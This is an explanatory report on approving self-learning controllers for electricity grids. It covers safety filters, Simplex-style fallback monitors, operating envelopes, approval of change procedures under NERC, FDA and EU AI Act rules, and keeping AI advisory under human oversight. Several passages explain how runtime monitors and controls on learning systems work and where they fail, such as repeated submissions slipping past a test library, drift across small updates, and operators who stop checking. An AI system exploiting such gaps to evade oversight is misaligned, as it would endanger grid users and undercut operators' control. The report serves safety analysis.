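In the voltage example, suppose *b* = 1, the learned gain is 3 and the limit on the deviation is 5 percent. If the deviation is 4 percent, the controller proposes a correction of 12, which would take the deviation to −8 percent. The filter cuts the correction to 9, so the deviation stops at −5 percent. The filter enforces the limit even though the gain is unsafe, so the approver does not need to know the gain.

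The filter did need the updated value of *b*. With the old value of 0.5, it would calculate a harmless deviation of −2 and let the full correction through, and the voltage would go to −8.

Filters for real grids are more complicated because a command to a governor or voltage regulator takes time to have an effect. By the time the voltage reaches its limit, it is too late to act. The filter designed by Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, therefore also restricts how fast the grid may approach each limit, and restricts it more as the limit gets closer. (CBF stands for control barrier function, the technical name for this type of safety measure.) At each step the filter solves

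minimise ‖*u* − *u*_proposed‖² + *κ* × (*ξ*₁² + *ξ*₂² + …)
subject to *A*ⱼ + *B*ⱼ · *u* ≥ *c*ⱼ − *ξ*ⱼ for every limit *j*, with *u*_min ≤ *u* ≤ *u*_max and *ξ*ⱼ ≥ 0

Here *u* is the list of commands to all the plants. *A*ⱼ describes how the grid would move relative to limit *j* without a command, *B*ⱼ is the effect of the commands, and *c*ⱼ is the minimum needed to stay safe under the worst disturbance considered. The slack *ξ*ⱼ is the amount by which the filter lets a condition fail, and *κ* is the penalty for doing so.

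Without slack, the problem has no solution when the equipment is too weak to meet every condition. But slack also lets the filter allow a shortfall that it could have avoided. With a single limit and *B* = 1, a penalty of *κ* = 1 corrects half of the shortfall, and *κ* = 99 corrects 99 percent. An approver should therefore treat *κ* as one of the limits.

Albustami and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated grids. On a system with four generators, they raised every load by 5 percent within a fifth of a second. The voltage broke its limit without the filter but not with it. On a ten-generator model of the New England grid, the filter prevented a collapse after a severe rise in load but did not keep every voltage within its limits.

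When the four-generator system lost a generator, the filter could not prevent a violation because it could adjust the governors only by a limited amount, and no permitted command would have kept the frequency in bounds. If the band was half a hertz on a 60-hertz grid, the results imply that the filter reduced the largest frequency deviation from about 0.66 hertz to about 0.62 hertz. A filter cannot supply power that the plants don't have, so an approver has to check the strength of the equipment as well as the software.

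The approver also can't ignore the controller entirely. The filter's conditions apply to any proposed command, but the proof of safety assumes that the grid stays within the region where the model is valid. Albustami and colleagues propose checking this assumption with an offline calculation that includes the ordinary controller. If that controller kept learning, the calculation would go out of date unless it covered every command the controller might propose.

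Even a filter that works perfectly can leave the grid in a poor state. In the voltage example, the first correction left the deviation at −5. The controller now proposes a correction of −15, which would take the deviation to +10, but the filter reduces the correction so that the deviation stops at +5. From then on the voltage bounces between its two limits. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a related problem, in which many simulated paths got stuck at the edges of obstacles instead of reaching their target. Training the controller and the filter together fixed this, but the operator cannot approve a filter just once if it changes with the controller. A simpler precaution is to record how often the filter intervenes, because frequent interventions suggest that the controller has learned something bad.

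### Switching to a fallback controller

When the learning controller is about to cause a violation, monitored switching replaces it with a simpler, approved controller. Engineers developed this design, known as Simplex, in the 1990s to make upgrades to running control systems safe.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. At speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a*, the rover needs *v*²/2*a* to stop. The rover is in the "recoverable region" if the nearest obstacle is further away than that, and the monitor must switch before the rover leaves this region.

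In the microgrid of Damare and colleagues, the fallback is a conventional droop controller and the voltage must stay within 3 percent of its target. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the system goes through these steps:

1. The neural network proposes an action.
2. The monitor estimates the safety measure one step ahead and subtracts the largest error that the estimate could contain.
3. If the result is zero or less, the droop controller takes over. It also takes over if the microgrid is too near the edge of the range for which the error calculation holds.
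4. The network regains control once another switch is unlikely within the next few steps.

A cautious monitor might switch away from the learning controller so often that it would hardly ever run. To test for this, Damare and colleagues used a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the monitor switched away from it about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have broken its limit. They also looked for slightly altered inputs that would make the network act unsafely. Starting from 100,000 states, they found eight, six and five such cases in three layouts of the microgrid. The monitor kept the voltage within its limit in all of these cases, whereas the network alone did not in any of them.

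The network can also learn from these failures. The design by Phan and colleagues retrains the network only while the fallback controller is in charge, so the network never changes while it is operating the equipment. When Damare and colleagues retrained their network this way, it still failed in some of the cases when the fallback phases were short, but in none when they were longer. The microgrid's safety did not depend on the retraining, because the monitor was still in place.

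The fallback controller may not need to be verified in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that step with checks during operation that use no internal information about either controller. However, their examples are groups of robots and F-16 aircraft rather than power grids, and the checks still have to predict the effect of a command.

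Damare and colleagues derived their monitor from equations for the microgrid. The voltages from those equations matched a more detailed simulator to within about 0.2 percent, but each layout needed its own polynomial. The neural network kept the voltage close to its target when the diesel generator disconnected during a run, but the monitor's proof covered only one layout at a time. After a line outage on a real grid, the controller could adapt to the new conditions while the monitor still enforced limits for the old ones.

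On a large grid, a severe fault could make many plants switch to their fallback controllers at once, so planners would need to study the grid with only the learning controllers running, with only the fallback controllers, and with a mixture of the two.

### Operating envelopes for homes and small businesses

Some electricity networks already set limits that apply regardless of what operates behind them. Rooftop solar panels in the same area all produce most at midday, when demand is often low, and their exports can overload local lines or push the voltage too high. Networks used to respond with expensive upgrades or low, fixed export limits, according to *Dynamic Operating Envelope Policy in the National Electricity Market* (2022), an Australian policy document. An operating envelope, by contrast, is a limit that varies with time and place. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes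 envelopes that cover both exports and imports.

The distribution company estimates how much power its lines can take, divides this capacity among its customers and sends each one a limit that the customer's equipment must stay within. Most of the time the limit hardly matters. According to the news site RenewEconomy, most customers in a South Australian trial that started in 2021 could export up to 10 kilowatts 98 percent of the time, and the alternative was a fixed limit of 1.5 kilowatts. In modelling cited in IEEFA's *How rapid implementation of flexible exports could maximise rooftop solar* (2024), the limit is also below 10 kilowatts only about 2 percent of the time, or some 175 hours a year.

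These limits are in regular use for solar exports, and their use is spreading. In Victoria, Powercor's *Flexible exports is coming* (2026) announced a first phase, starting on 1 July 2026, for customers who would otherwise have a fixed export limit of zero. According to ENX Consulting, South Australia and Western Australia are moving to a common communication standard, CSIP-AUS, and mandatory requirements in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory were due to start in July 2026.

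A home battery connected in this way could run any learning algorithm, and the distribution company would have little reason to ask about it. Envelopes exist to fit more solar power onto the network, but they also show that a company can manage many devices by their effects, without approving each version of their software. Papalia and colleagues treat envelopes as related to the safety filters used on drones and self-driving cars.

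But envelopes control much less than a full safety filter. A limit in kilowatts does not restrict how quickly the power changes. A battery could switch between zero and 10 kilowatts every few seconds and still comply, and if 100,000 batteries did this in unison, the supply would swing by 1,000 megawatts. The inverter's certificate has to cover these fast changes, so approval again depends on the assumption that the certified unit stays the same.

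The envelope is also only as accurate as the company's knowledge of its network. Papalia and colleagues explain that distribution companies have to infer the voltage at most points from a few sensors. They also say researchers do not yet know how such limits would affect other services. For example, a battery already at its export limit cannot supply more power when the frequency falls.

Other uses are less developed. ARENA's *DEIP Dynamic Operating Envelopes Workstream Outcomes Report*, from a national working group, concentrates on exports and mentions water heaters, batteries and electric vehicles as flexible loads that could be managed later. The Australian Energy Regulator was still working out which regulations the limits required when it published *Flexible Export limits* (2023).

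### Published conditions that owners check themselves

An envelope sets how much power a device may export. *Decentralized Certification of Regional Pole Placement via Positive Functions* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes conditions on how the device responds to disturbances, while leaving its owner free to choose the controller. The paper starts from a problem like that of the two voltage controllers that are safe alone but unsafe together. The operator knows the network but not the controls inside each device, and each owner knows only its own device, so nobody has enough information to calculate how the whole system will behave.

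The method divides the calculation between the grid operator and the device owners. The operator decides how quickly disturbances must die out and how much oscillation is acceptable. It then uses the network data to work out a minimum score for each target, and publishes the scores with the range of voltages to expect. The owners use their private models to calculate their own devices' scores. If every device reaches the minimum scores, a theorem guarantees that the whole system meets the targets.

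The theorem extends an older result that a disturbance cannot grow if every device absorbs its energy and so does the network that joins them. Sun and colleagues transform the equations so that the same reasoning proves the stronger result that the disturbance dies out at a specified rate.

A test of the method used a simulated direct-current microgrid with 14 battery units, 10 solar plants and 15 loads. The operator required disturbances to settle in about 0.36 seconds, which corresponded to a minimum score of 0.1617. The microgrid missed this target with its default gains. After the owners retuned their units separately, the two types of battery unit scored at least 0.380 and 0.604, and the microgrid met all the targets. In the worst case, voltages settled 0.16 seconds after a 10 percent rise in load, down from 0.49 seconds before retuning.

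Once the operator has published the conditions, an owner can change a controller's gains, or even its structure, without telling anyone. The conditions hold over a range of solar output and load, and a single set covered all 35 line outages that did not split the microgrid. They therefore cover the weakened grid in the voltage example, as long as the operator anticipated the outage. If the network changes in some other way, the operator publishes new scores, and owners recheck their devices only if the requirements have become stricter.

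The guarantee greatly restricts the choice of gains. Each battery unit has two gains, one for the present error and one for the accumulated error. Of the gains that would have met the targets, the conditions allow only 5.7 percent for the first type of unit and 11.7 percent for the second. By the paper's formulas, a unit of the second type with a first gain of 1.2 passes if the other gain is 29 and fails if it is 28. A learning algorithm would have little room to explore. It would have more if the operator set a single target, because the conditions then allow at least 32 percent of the suitable gains.

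Sun and colleagues do not discuss controllers that learn, but the test for these battery units consists of a few inequalities, so software could run it before every update and reject any gains that failed. The theorem treats the gains as constant, however, and a controller that kept changing them would need a further proof, because switching between safe settings can itself be unsafe. The proposal has so far been tested only in simulations of a direct-current microgrid, and Sun and colleagues leave alternating-current grids to future work. An operator that adopted it would be trusting each owner's private model, despite the poor records that Texas RE found.

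## The case for approving the procedure for changes

A safety filter depends on a model of the grid, and somebody has to revise that model when a line closes or a large plant opens. The owner may also want to widen a gain's permitted range or replace the learning algorithm. Approved limits reduce the number of changes that need review, but some still need it. Instead of reviewing each one, the grid operator could approve the owner's procedure for making changes: who proposes them, which tests they must pass, who releases them and how staff undo them. A version that has passed through that procedure would then need no separate approval.

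### Fewer reviews, and better ones

In the earlier example of weekly submissions, planners would have about half a working day for each version. If they instead reviewed the procedure of each of the 1,834 owners once every five years, they would do about 367 reviews a year, or fewer than two each. They could then spend weeks on each procedure and look closely at how it had worked.

The people who carry out changes are scarce too. The *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional entities, describes owners who needed new inverter settings to comply with PRC-029 but could not find enough qualified manufacturer staff or contractors. The backlog made the deadlines increasingly hard to meet. Those were one-off changes to fixed controllers, so weekly changes would be feasible only if most of the work were automated.

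For a solar plant's voltage controller, an approved procedure might run as follows:

1. Engineers retrain a copy of the controller on the past month's measurements.
2. Software runs the copy through a library of simulated faults and recorded disturbances, some of which the engineers kept out of the training data.
3. The software rejects the copy if any result misses the criteria that the grid operator approved, such as a minimum response to low frequency.
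4. A named engineer releases the new version to one inverter, then to a tenth of the plant, then to the rest.
5. The old version stays installed, and the plant returns to it if measurements depart from the simulation.

The operator would examine the library, the criteria and the release records, but not each retrained copy. The tests in step 2 need an accurate simulation of the new version, so the owner could send planners an updated dynamic model with every release, which would address much of the worry about outdated models.

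Online learning fits this procedure less easily because it has no pause between learning and use. The owner could create one by letting a background copy learn continuously and transferring its parameters to the live controller only after they pass the tests, but that is periodic retraining at very short intervals.

### How CIP-010-5 replaced the baseline

NERC's cybersecurity rules have already moved in this direction. NERC's *CIP-010-5* sets out how owners must authorise, test and monitor changes to the computer systems that run the grid, if those systems are in NERC's high-impact or medium-impact categories. Its predecessor, CIP-010-4, relies on a "baseline", a list of what is installed on each system. NERC's *Final Draft of CIP-010-5* (2024) marks the differences line by line. The main ones are:

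| | CIP-010-4 | CIP-010-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Required record | Operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, network ports, security patches | No prescribed baseline |
| Changes that need authorisation | Any departure from the baseline | Changes that alter how a cyber security control behaves |
| Deadline for updating the record | 30 days | None |
| Testing before release, for high-impact systems | In conditions that model the baseline | In a close copy of the live system, or with care on the live system |
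| Check every 35 days, for high-impact systems | Changes to the baseline | Unauthorised changes in seven categories |

Automation prompted the rewrite. Control rooms increasingly use virtual machines, which are software versions of computers that share the same hardware. A virtual machine may exist for months only as a file. When it starts, it can be held in an isolated part of the network until software has patched it. Many machines can also start from one parent file, so a single patch changes them all. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024), updating a baseline within 30 days of every such change is not a security objective. The drafters chose to focus on authorising the changes that matter.

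Under the new test, an owner must authorise any change that alters the behaviour of a technical control serving either of two other standards. CIP-005 covers network perimeters and remote access, and CIP-007 covers matters such as open ports, patches, malware, logging and passwords. For example, an administrator alters a control by changing the password policy, but a user does not alter one by picking a new password.

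The drafters treat anti-malware software the same way. An owner must authorise a change to how the software gets its updates, but not the regular signature updates that let it recognise new malware. Supporters of approving procedures want much the same arrangement for learned parameters.

The owner of a high-impact system must also test each authorised change before using it, except in defined emergencies, and record how the test environment differs from the live one. Owners of both high-impact and medium-impact systems must verify after a change that the altered controls still work. The 35-day check for high-impact systems covers items including installed software, network access, logging and the status of user accounts, and the owner must investigate any unauthorised change. NERC deliberately set no deadline for authorisation, so staff can make an urgent change first and get it authorised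 later.

The standard also accepts "change records authorizing systems to automate changes" as evidence of authorisation. A person can therefore authorise a system once and let it make many changes. Logs from software that automatically corrects deviations can count as evidence of testing. This is close to approving a procedure, except that the owner gives the approval and NERC's auditors check the records afterwards.

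### The binding date and the dispute over exceptions

FERC (2026) approved CIP-010-5 and ten related standards in Order No. 919, issued on 19 March 2026 and effective on 26 May. Compliance becomes mandatory on 1 July 2028, the first day of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months after the order took effect. ReliabilityFirst and IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) both list that date. Owners can adopt the standards early, at six, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect, and the first of those dates was 26 November 2026. Owners that have not adopted the standards have to keep their baselines for now.

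FERC's one serious objection was to the phrase "per system capability", which appears in several of the new standards and lets an owner skip a duty that its equipment cannot perform and choose another safeguard. In CIP-010-5 the phrase applies to the 35-day monitoring. Under the old rules, owners had to apply for such exceptions. Industry groups argued that the application process delayed security improvements and that ordinary audits would be enough to monitor the new exceptions.

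FERC agreed to drop prior approval but would not rely on audits alone. Audits might not show soon enough how many exceptions owners were using or what they were doing instead, and the new scheme had no track record. FERC ordered NERC to write clear criteria, require owners to report their exceptions, and send FERC anonymised totals every year.

A grid operator that approved learning procedures would need similar reports on how many versions each owner had tested, rejected, released and withdrawn. If an owner never rejected a version, the operator would have reason to examine that owner's procedure more closely. Without these reports, the operator might not discover a lax procedure until an audit or a blackout.

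### What a cybersecurity rule misses

CIP-010-5 is a useful pattern for a rule on learning controllers, but it does not itself regulate what they learn. If a controller learns to respond half as strongly to low frequency, its ports, passwords and logs stay the same. The standard does not require the owner to authorise the change, because no cyber security control behaves differently.

Whether a change needs authorisation may depend more on how it reaches the controller than on what it does. NERC lists software updates among the changes that may alter a security control. An owner might therefore have to authorise a retrained controller that arrived as a new software file, but not one that had learned the same gains on site. Even for the new file, the required tests would cover security, not frequency response. The old baseline also left out learned gains.

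Many plants are also outside the standard's scope, because a generating site normally reaches the medium-impact category at 1,500 megawatts and most solar plants are far smaller. An operational version of the rule would need a lower threshold and a different test. For example, an owner might have to authorise any mechanism that could alter a plant's response to frequency or voltage. MOD-026-2 already identifies changes of this kind, but it requires only a new model of the plant afterwards. The rule would also have to bind suppliers, since a utility may not notice when a vendor updates a controller's model.

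The treatment of anti-malware updates looks less reassuring after 19 July 2024, when a routine content update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update changed what CrowdStrike's software looked for but not the program itself. The computers crashed because the update used a 21st input value, while the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike had checked the update with automatic validation software, but that software was also faulty. The company released new versions of its program in stages but sent content updates like this one to all customers at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff then had to repair many of the machines by hand.

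CrowdStrike's update procedure contributed to its 2024 outage because it gave weaker protection to a type of update considered minor. A grid operator would make the same mistake if it exempted "parameter updates" from staged release.

### Electricity control under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses systems that keep learning, but its main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI intended for use as a safety component in the supply of electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger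 health and safety.

An AI system that trips a faulty line is therefore probably high-risk, and one that schedules a battery to earn more money probably isn't. Frequency and voltage controllers are harder to classify. A provider could describe one as an optimiser, but its failure might contribute to a blackout that endangers people. Recital 55 of the original Act adds to the doubt by describing safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. This does not fit a governor well, because a power plant needs one to run normally.

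Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk learning controller to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A voltage controller that works well could create such a loop. It would keep the voltage near its target, so nearly all its new data would come from small deviations. It might then learn that gentle responses were always enough, and respond too weakly to a severe disturbance. Keeping old records of severe disturbances in the training data would help prevent this.

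The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the first conformity assessment must have covered them. The 2026 amendments kept this exception.

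It is unclear how much retraining the exception covers. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, considers an employer that regularly retrains a hiring system on the latest 12 months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. CERRE treats the case as ambiguous, with the answer depending heavily on what the first assessment anticipated. Providers choose how broad that assessment is, so a company selling a grid controller would have reason to describe its future changes as broadly as possible.

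That company would also assess its own system using internal checks, as providers of electricity systems do now. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. The provider would write the list of permitted changes and then judge whether the list was adequate. National authorities could investigate later. They would keep this role even if the provider had also built the general-purpose AI model underneath the grid system, although the amendments otherwise place such combinations under the EU's AI Office.

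None of this is binding yet for electricity. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products under EU product-safety laws. A provider that lawfully sells or puts into service one unit before the requirements apply can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly.

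Like type tests, this assumes that identical units stay identical. A provider could argue that a learning controller's design is its algorithm, which never changes, even if the units eventually behave differently from one another. The recital on the grace period does not address that argument.

### Medical devices and their planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. A law passed in December 2022 lets a manufacturer include a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell a medical device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

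The FDA's 2024 guidance on AI devices recommends that a plan first describe the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A protocol then explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each new version. The plan also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination. The FDA wants a limited number of changes that the manufacturer can verify, so a promise to improve the model would not be enough. The device must also stay within its intended use. If a new version fails the planned tests, the manufacturer should not release it.

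Caption Guidance, an early example, analyses live ultrasound images of the heart and shows medical staff how to move the probe. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 after studies that included nurses who were not ultrasound specialists. In a 2021 action plan, the FDA highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan for future modifications.

The 2022 law also guards against gradual drift. Manufacturers can get many devices cleared by showing they are equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA originally reviewed.

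Grid operators would need a similar safeguard. Suppose a procedure lets each new version of a controller respond up to 2 percent less strongly to low frequency than the version before. After a year of fortnightly updates, the ten plants that should supply 167 megawatts might supply only 99, even though every version passed its test. If each version instead had to stay within 2 percent of the original, the plants would still supply at least 163 megawatts.

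The guidance does not rule out online learning. A plan can include changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals or patients, but it has to specify how to test them. No authorised plan is known to let a device learn from new data and adopt the result without supervision.

However, the FDA has cleared adaptive controllers. The iLet Bionic Pancreas, cleared in 2023, starts with only the user's body weight and then adjusts insulin doses based on glucose readings. The FDA could examine the rule for adjusting the doses, along with clinical results. This makes the device more like an adaptive governor with a fixed adjustment rule than a neural network that modifies itself.

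In 2017 the FDA also chose nine companies, including Apple, Roche and Samsung, for a more ambitious pilot to see whether it could certify a software developer's general quality and then review its products more lightly. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such a system would need new legislation. The change control plans it does use each cover one device and a specific set of changes, so a grid operator that approved an owner's whole engineering department would be going well beyond them.

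### Can anyone describe a learner in advance?

Both the EU exception and the FDA's plans require the manufacturer to describe the changes as well as the procedure. A manufacturer can do this for a simple adaptive controller. In the earlier voltage example, the gain that removes a deviation in one step is 1/*b*, where *b* is how strongly the voltage responds to a correction. If *b* stays between 0.5 and 1, a good algorithm should settle on a gain between 1 and 2, and its designer can state that range in the application. Like a permitted range of gains, this description holds only while *b* stays within the assumed range.

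Nobody can write a comparable description of a large neural network. Two sets of parameters can give almost the same results in ordinary conditions but behave differently in a rare fault. The manufacturer can describe only the intended performance, for example that the voltage will settle within half a second in each of 500 test disturbances, so in practice the operator is approving the tests. NERC's warning about extrapolating from small disturbances to large ones applies too, so the test library needs severe faults, simulated with accurate models.

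Repeated testing weakens even a good library. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe version 5 percent of the time. If engineers submit ten unsafe versions, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Software that produces a new candidate every hour would soon reach ten. The procedure should therefore limit the number of attempts, or keep some disturbances secret until the final test.

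Staged release and rollback are good at catching faults that show up in normal operation, such as a slow oscillation, but much worse at catching rare ones. The two Odessa disturbances were 391 days apart, and a controller updated every fortnight would have gone through about 28 versions between them. Most of those versions would have been replaced without meeting a comparable disturbance, so their clean records would be weak evidence of how they would have handled one. Rollback is also too slow to stop inverters from tripping in the first second of a disturbance, as they can.

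A planned change to one system can cause problems in others. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to raise an alarm if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The alarm system sets its thresholds partly from the first system's scores. An update covered by a pre-declared plan makes those scores more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system, which has not been changed, was validated on the old scores and may now perform worse.

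Grids have many such links. A better solar forecast could make a controller tuned to the old forecast's errors perform worse, and a plant that responded faster could interact badly with a neighbouring plant. A procedure that covers only one owner's tests would miss both problems. The grid operator could require joint simulations for some changes, but would then have to do some of the case-by-case work that the procedure was meant to avoid.

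It could limit that work by letting the procedure cover routine retraining and requiring separate approval for any change that affects the response to severe faults. This is practical for a controller with four gains and separate protection functions, but less so for a single neural network that handles both control and protection, because one round of retraining can change both.

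## The case for keeping learning systems advisory

If one neural network handles both control and protection, its owner can also disconnect it from the equipment. The network keeps learning but only sends recommendations to a control room, where a person decides whether to carry them out. The inverters, governors and relays keep the controls that the grid operator approved, so the type tests still apply and the planners' models still describe the plant. If an update makes the recommendations worse, the person in the control room has a chance to reject them before they affect the equipment.

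Control room operators could use help from learning systems. In 2022, CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group that looked at machine learning as a way to relieve data overload and the growing mental load on operators. ERCOT expects machine learning to give its operators real-time recommendations for faster, better-informed decisions at critical moments.

### The final say

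NERC made the case in a nonbinding white paper on AI in real-time operations, published in November 2024. NERC wants the human operator to have the final say. It also warns that a self-updating system's past reliability may not match its present reliability, and it asks for version control.

The warning about past reliability has a statistical basis. Suppose an operator has followed 200 recommendations over a year and all of them were good. If the system never changed and the situations were comparable, the operator could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of its recommendations are bad. If the system updated itself every week, only about four of the 200 came from the present version, and four good recommendations alone cannot rule out an error rate of 50 percent. The other 196 are still some evidence if the updates were small. With version control, the operator can know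 when the system changed, but cannot see how large the change was.

People also know things that the measurements don't show, such as that a repair crew is working near a line or that a meter has been reading high all week. Someone must also be accountable for the outcome. Under *TOP 001 AB 6*, a rule from Alberta's grid operator, AESO, that takes effect in January 2028, each operator of a transmission facility must act to maintain reliability in its area. Its evidence of having done so may include operator logs and time-stamped voice recordings. The rule does not forbid automation, because the duty falls on the organisation. But a company will find it easier to defend a decision that a trained employee made and can explain.

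### Checkpoints and a way back

The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers computers that control physical equipment in any critical industry.

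CISA and its partners advise owners to limit how much AI controls equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also think large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". For systems that only recommend, they suggest feeding the recommendations into the owner's existing change management process.

They do not rule out AI that rewrites its own control logic, but they want owners to add points where a person can intervene, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from a separate sensor or a change in the equipment's state. A solar plant might let its controller adjust a gain within an approved limit of 5 percent, but treat any larger change as advice and hold it until an engineer has looked at it.

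Owners should also decide in advance when to return to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a performance threshold. Non-AI control can mean the fallback controller discussed earlier, but CISA also has manual operation in mind. Manual operation works only if staff still know how to do it, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode those skills.

Some of the advice makes the advisory arrangement harder to bypass. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network to the AI system and give the system no persistent access back in. A recommendation then reaches the equipment only if a person or another program passes it on. The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from human users and ordinary machines, which would help investigators trace each decision to its source.

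### How far regulators accept automatic control

Regulators elsewhere mostly favour human oversight without insisting that a person approve every action. In Great Britain, Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) recommends human oversight from the earliest stage to control risk. Ofgem takes the view that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", but it accepts AI that controls physical equipment, such as battery storage, and suggests guardrails to keep the system in a safe state. This approach is closer to letting AI act within approved limits than to restricting it to advice. Ofgem considers the existing rules adequate for now and prefers to regulate outcomes.

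Ofgem has not decided what evidence it wants. Its call for input, *AI assurance* (2026), which closed in August, asked how much rigour suits safety-critical uses and noted that the industry has limited ways to monitor AI performance in real time. Its *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026) supports a "human-led, AI-assisted" approach more firmly, but the participants were discussing investment decisions, which take months.

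The British government's terms of reference for a *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025) mention the prospect of autonomous grids. In *AI deployment in electricity networks*, the review's leader, Lucy Yu, recommends moving to AI-enabled operation, with clear governance for increasing autonomy. The national system operator, NESO, has started more modestly with Volta, a control-room prototype that supports operators' decisions, according to its *AI First design discovery and prototyping*.

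The EU's AI Act allows a controller to act by itself as long as somebody can step in. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it safely. These people must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties are not yet binding for electricity.

In September 2025, China's National Energy Administration and planning commission published a plan to use at least five specialised AI models extensively across the energy industry, including in grids, by 2027. That adoption target does not settle who has the final say. Australia's cyber security centre co-wrote the CISA guidance, so it supports the same human checkpoints, but it does not regulate the electricity market.

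NERC has been more enthusiastic about automation than its white paper suggests. In *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, NERC listed voltage control and load-frequency control among the possible uses of AI. It also proposed that AI could make protection settings adaptive, so people would no longer have to change them. This view was preliminary and based partly on a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated information. FERC's more recent *Energized 2026* describes an order to NERC to examine predictive AI for reducing wildfire risk, a forecasting task that leaves the decisions to people.

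### Actions that cannot wait for a person

A person cannot approve a circuit breaker opening within a few milliseconds, and many slower actions are also too fast for human approval. In May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert about data centres and other computing loads. More than 1,000 megawatts of such load had disconnected within seconds in some events (Cuthrell, 2026, *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*). In a voluntary guideline issued the same month, NERC warned that sudden load changes leave operators little or no room to respond in real time (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects*).

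A rough calculation shows how little time there is. When load disappears, frequency initially rises at a rate of

(lost load × 60) / (2 × energy stored in the rotors) hertz per second

If the rotors on a 60-hertz grid store 200 gigawatt-seconds of energy, losing 1 gigawatt of load raises the frequency by 0.15 hertz per second. Without any automatic response, the frequency would reach 60.6 hertz in four seconds, and an operator would barely have had time to read a recommendation, let alone act on it.

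Emergencies that last minutes are difficult too. On 8 September 2011, the loss of one line in Arizona led within 11 minutes to a blackout for about 2.7 million customers in the south-western United States and Mexico. The National Research Council allows 15 to 30 minutes for operators to assess an unfamiliar situation. A good recommendation might have shortened the assessment, but only if the operators had acted on it without checking it thoroughly.

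Supporters of advisory systems reply that, for fast actions, the learning system can recommend settings in advance, which a fixed controller then applies in milliseconds. An engineer has days to consider a new droop setting or threshold for an emergency scheme. Dispatching power plants and planning maintenance also leave enough time for a person to decide.

This works less well for the fast-shifting oscillations that interest PNNL. If a control room had to approve new gains for 100 plants every hour, its staff would face a decision every 36 seconds and would probably approve most of the changes without reading them.

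### Why operators stop checking

NERC's white paper warns that operators can gradually start approving a system's recommendations without checking them. Psychologists have studied this habit for decades, mostly outside the power industry.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. These students noticed 59 percent of the events the aid failed to report, while students without an aid noticed 97 percent of them. Students with the aid also followed about 65 percent of its wrong instructions, even though other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted it.

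Students might simply be careless, but professionals make the same mistake. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists in a 2023 study to grade mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right grade:

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
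|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

The study had no group working without suggestions, so part of the gap could come from harder images. Still, the sequence resembles NERC's warning about a system that earns trust and then becomes less reliable.

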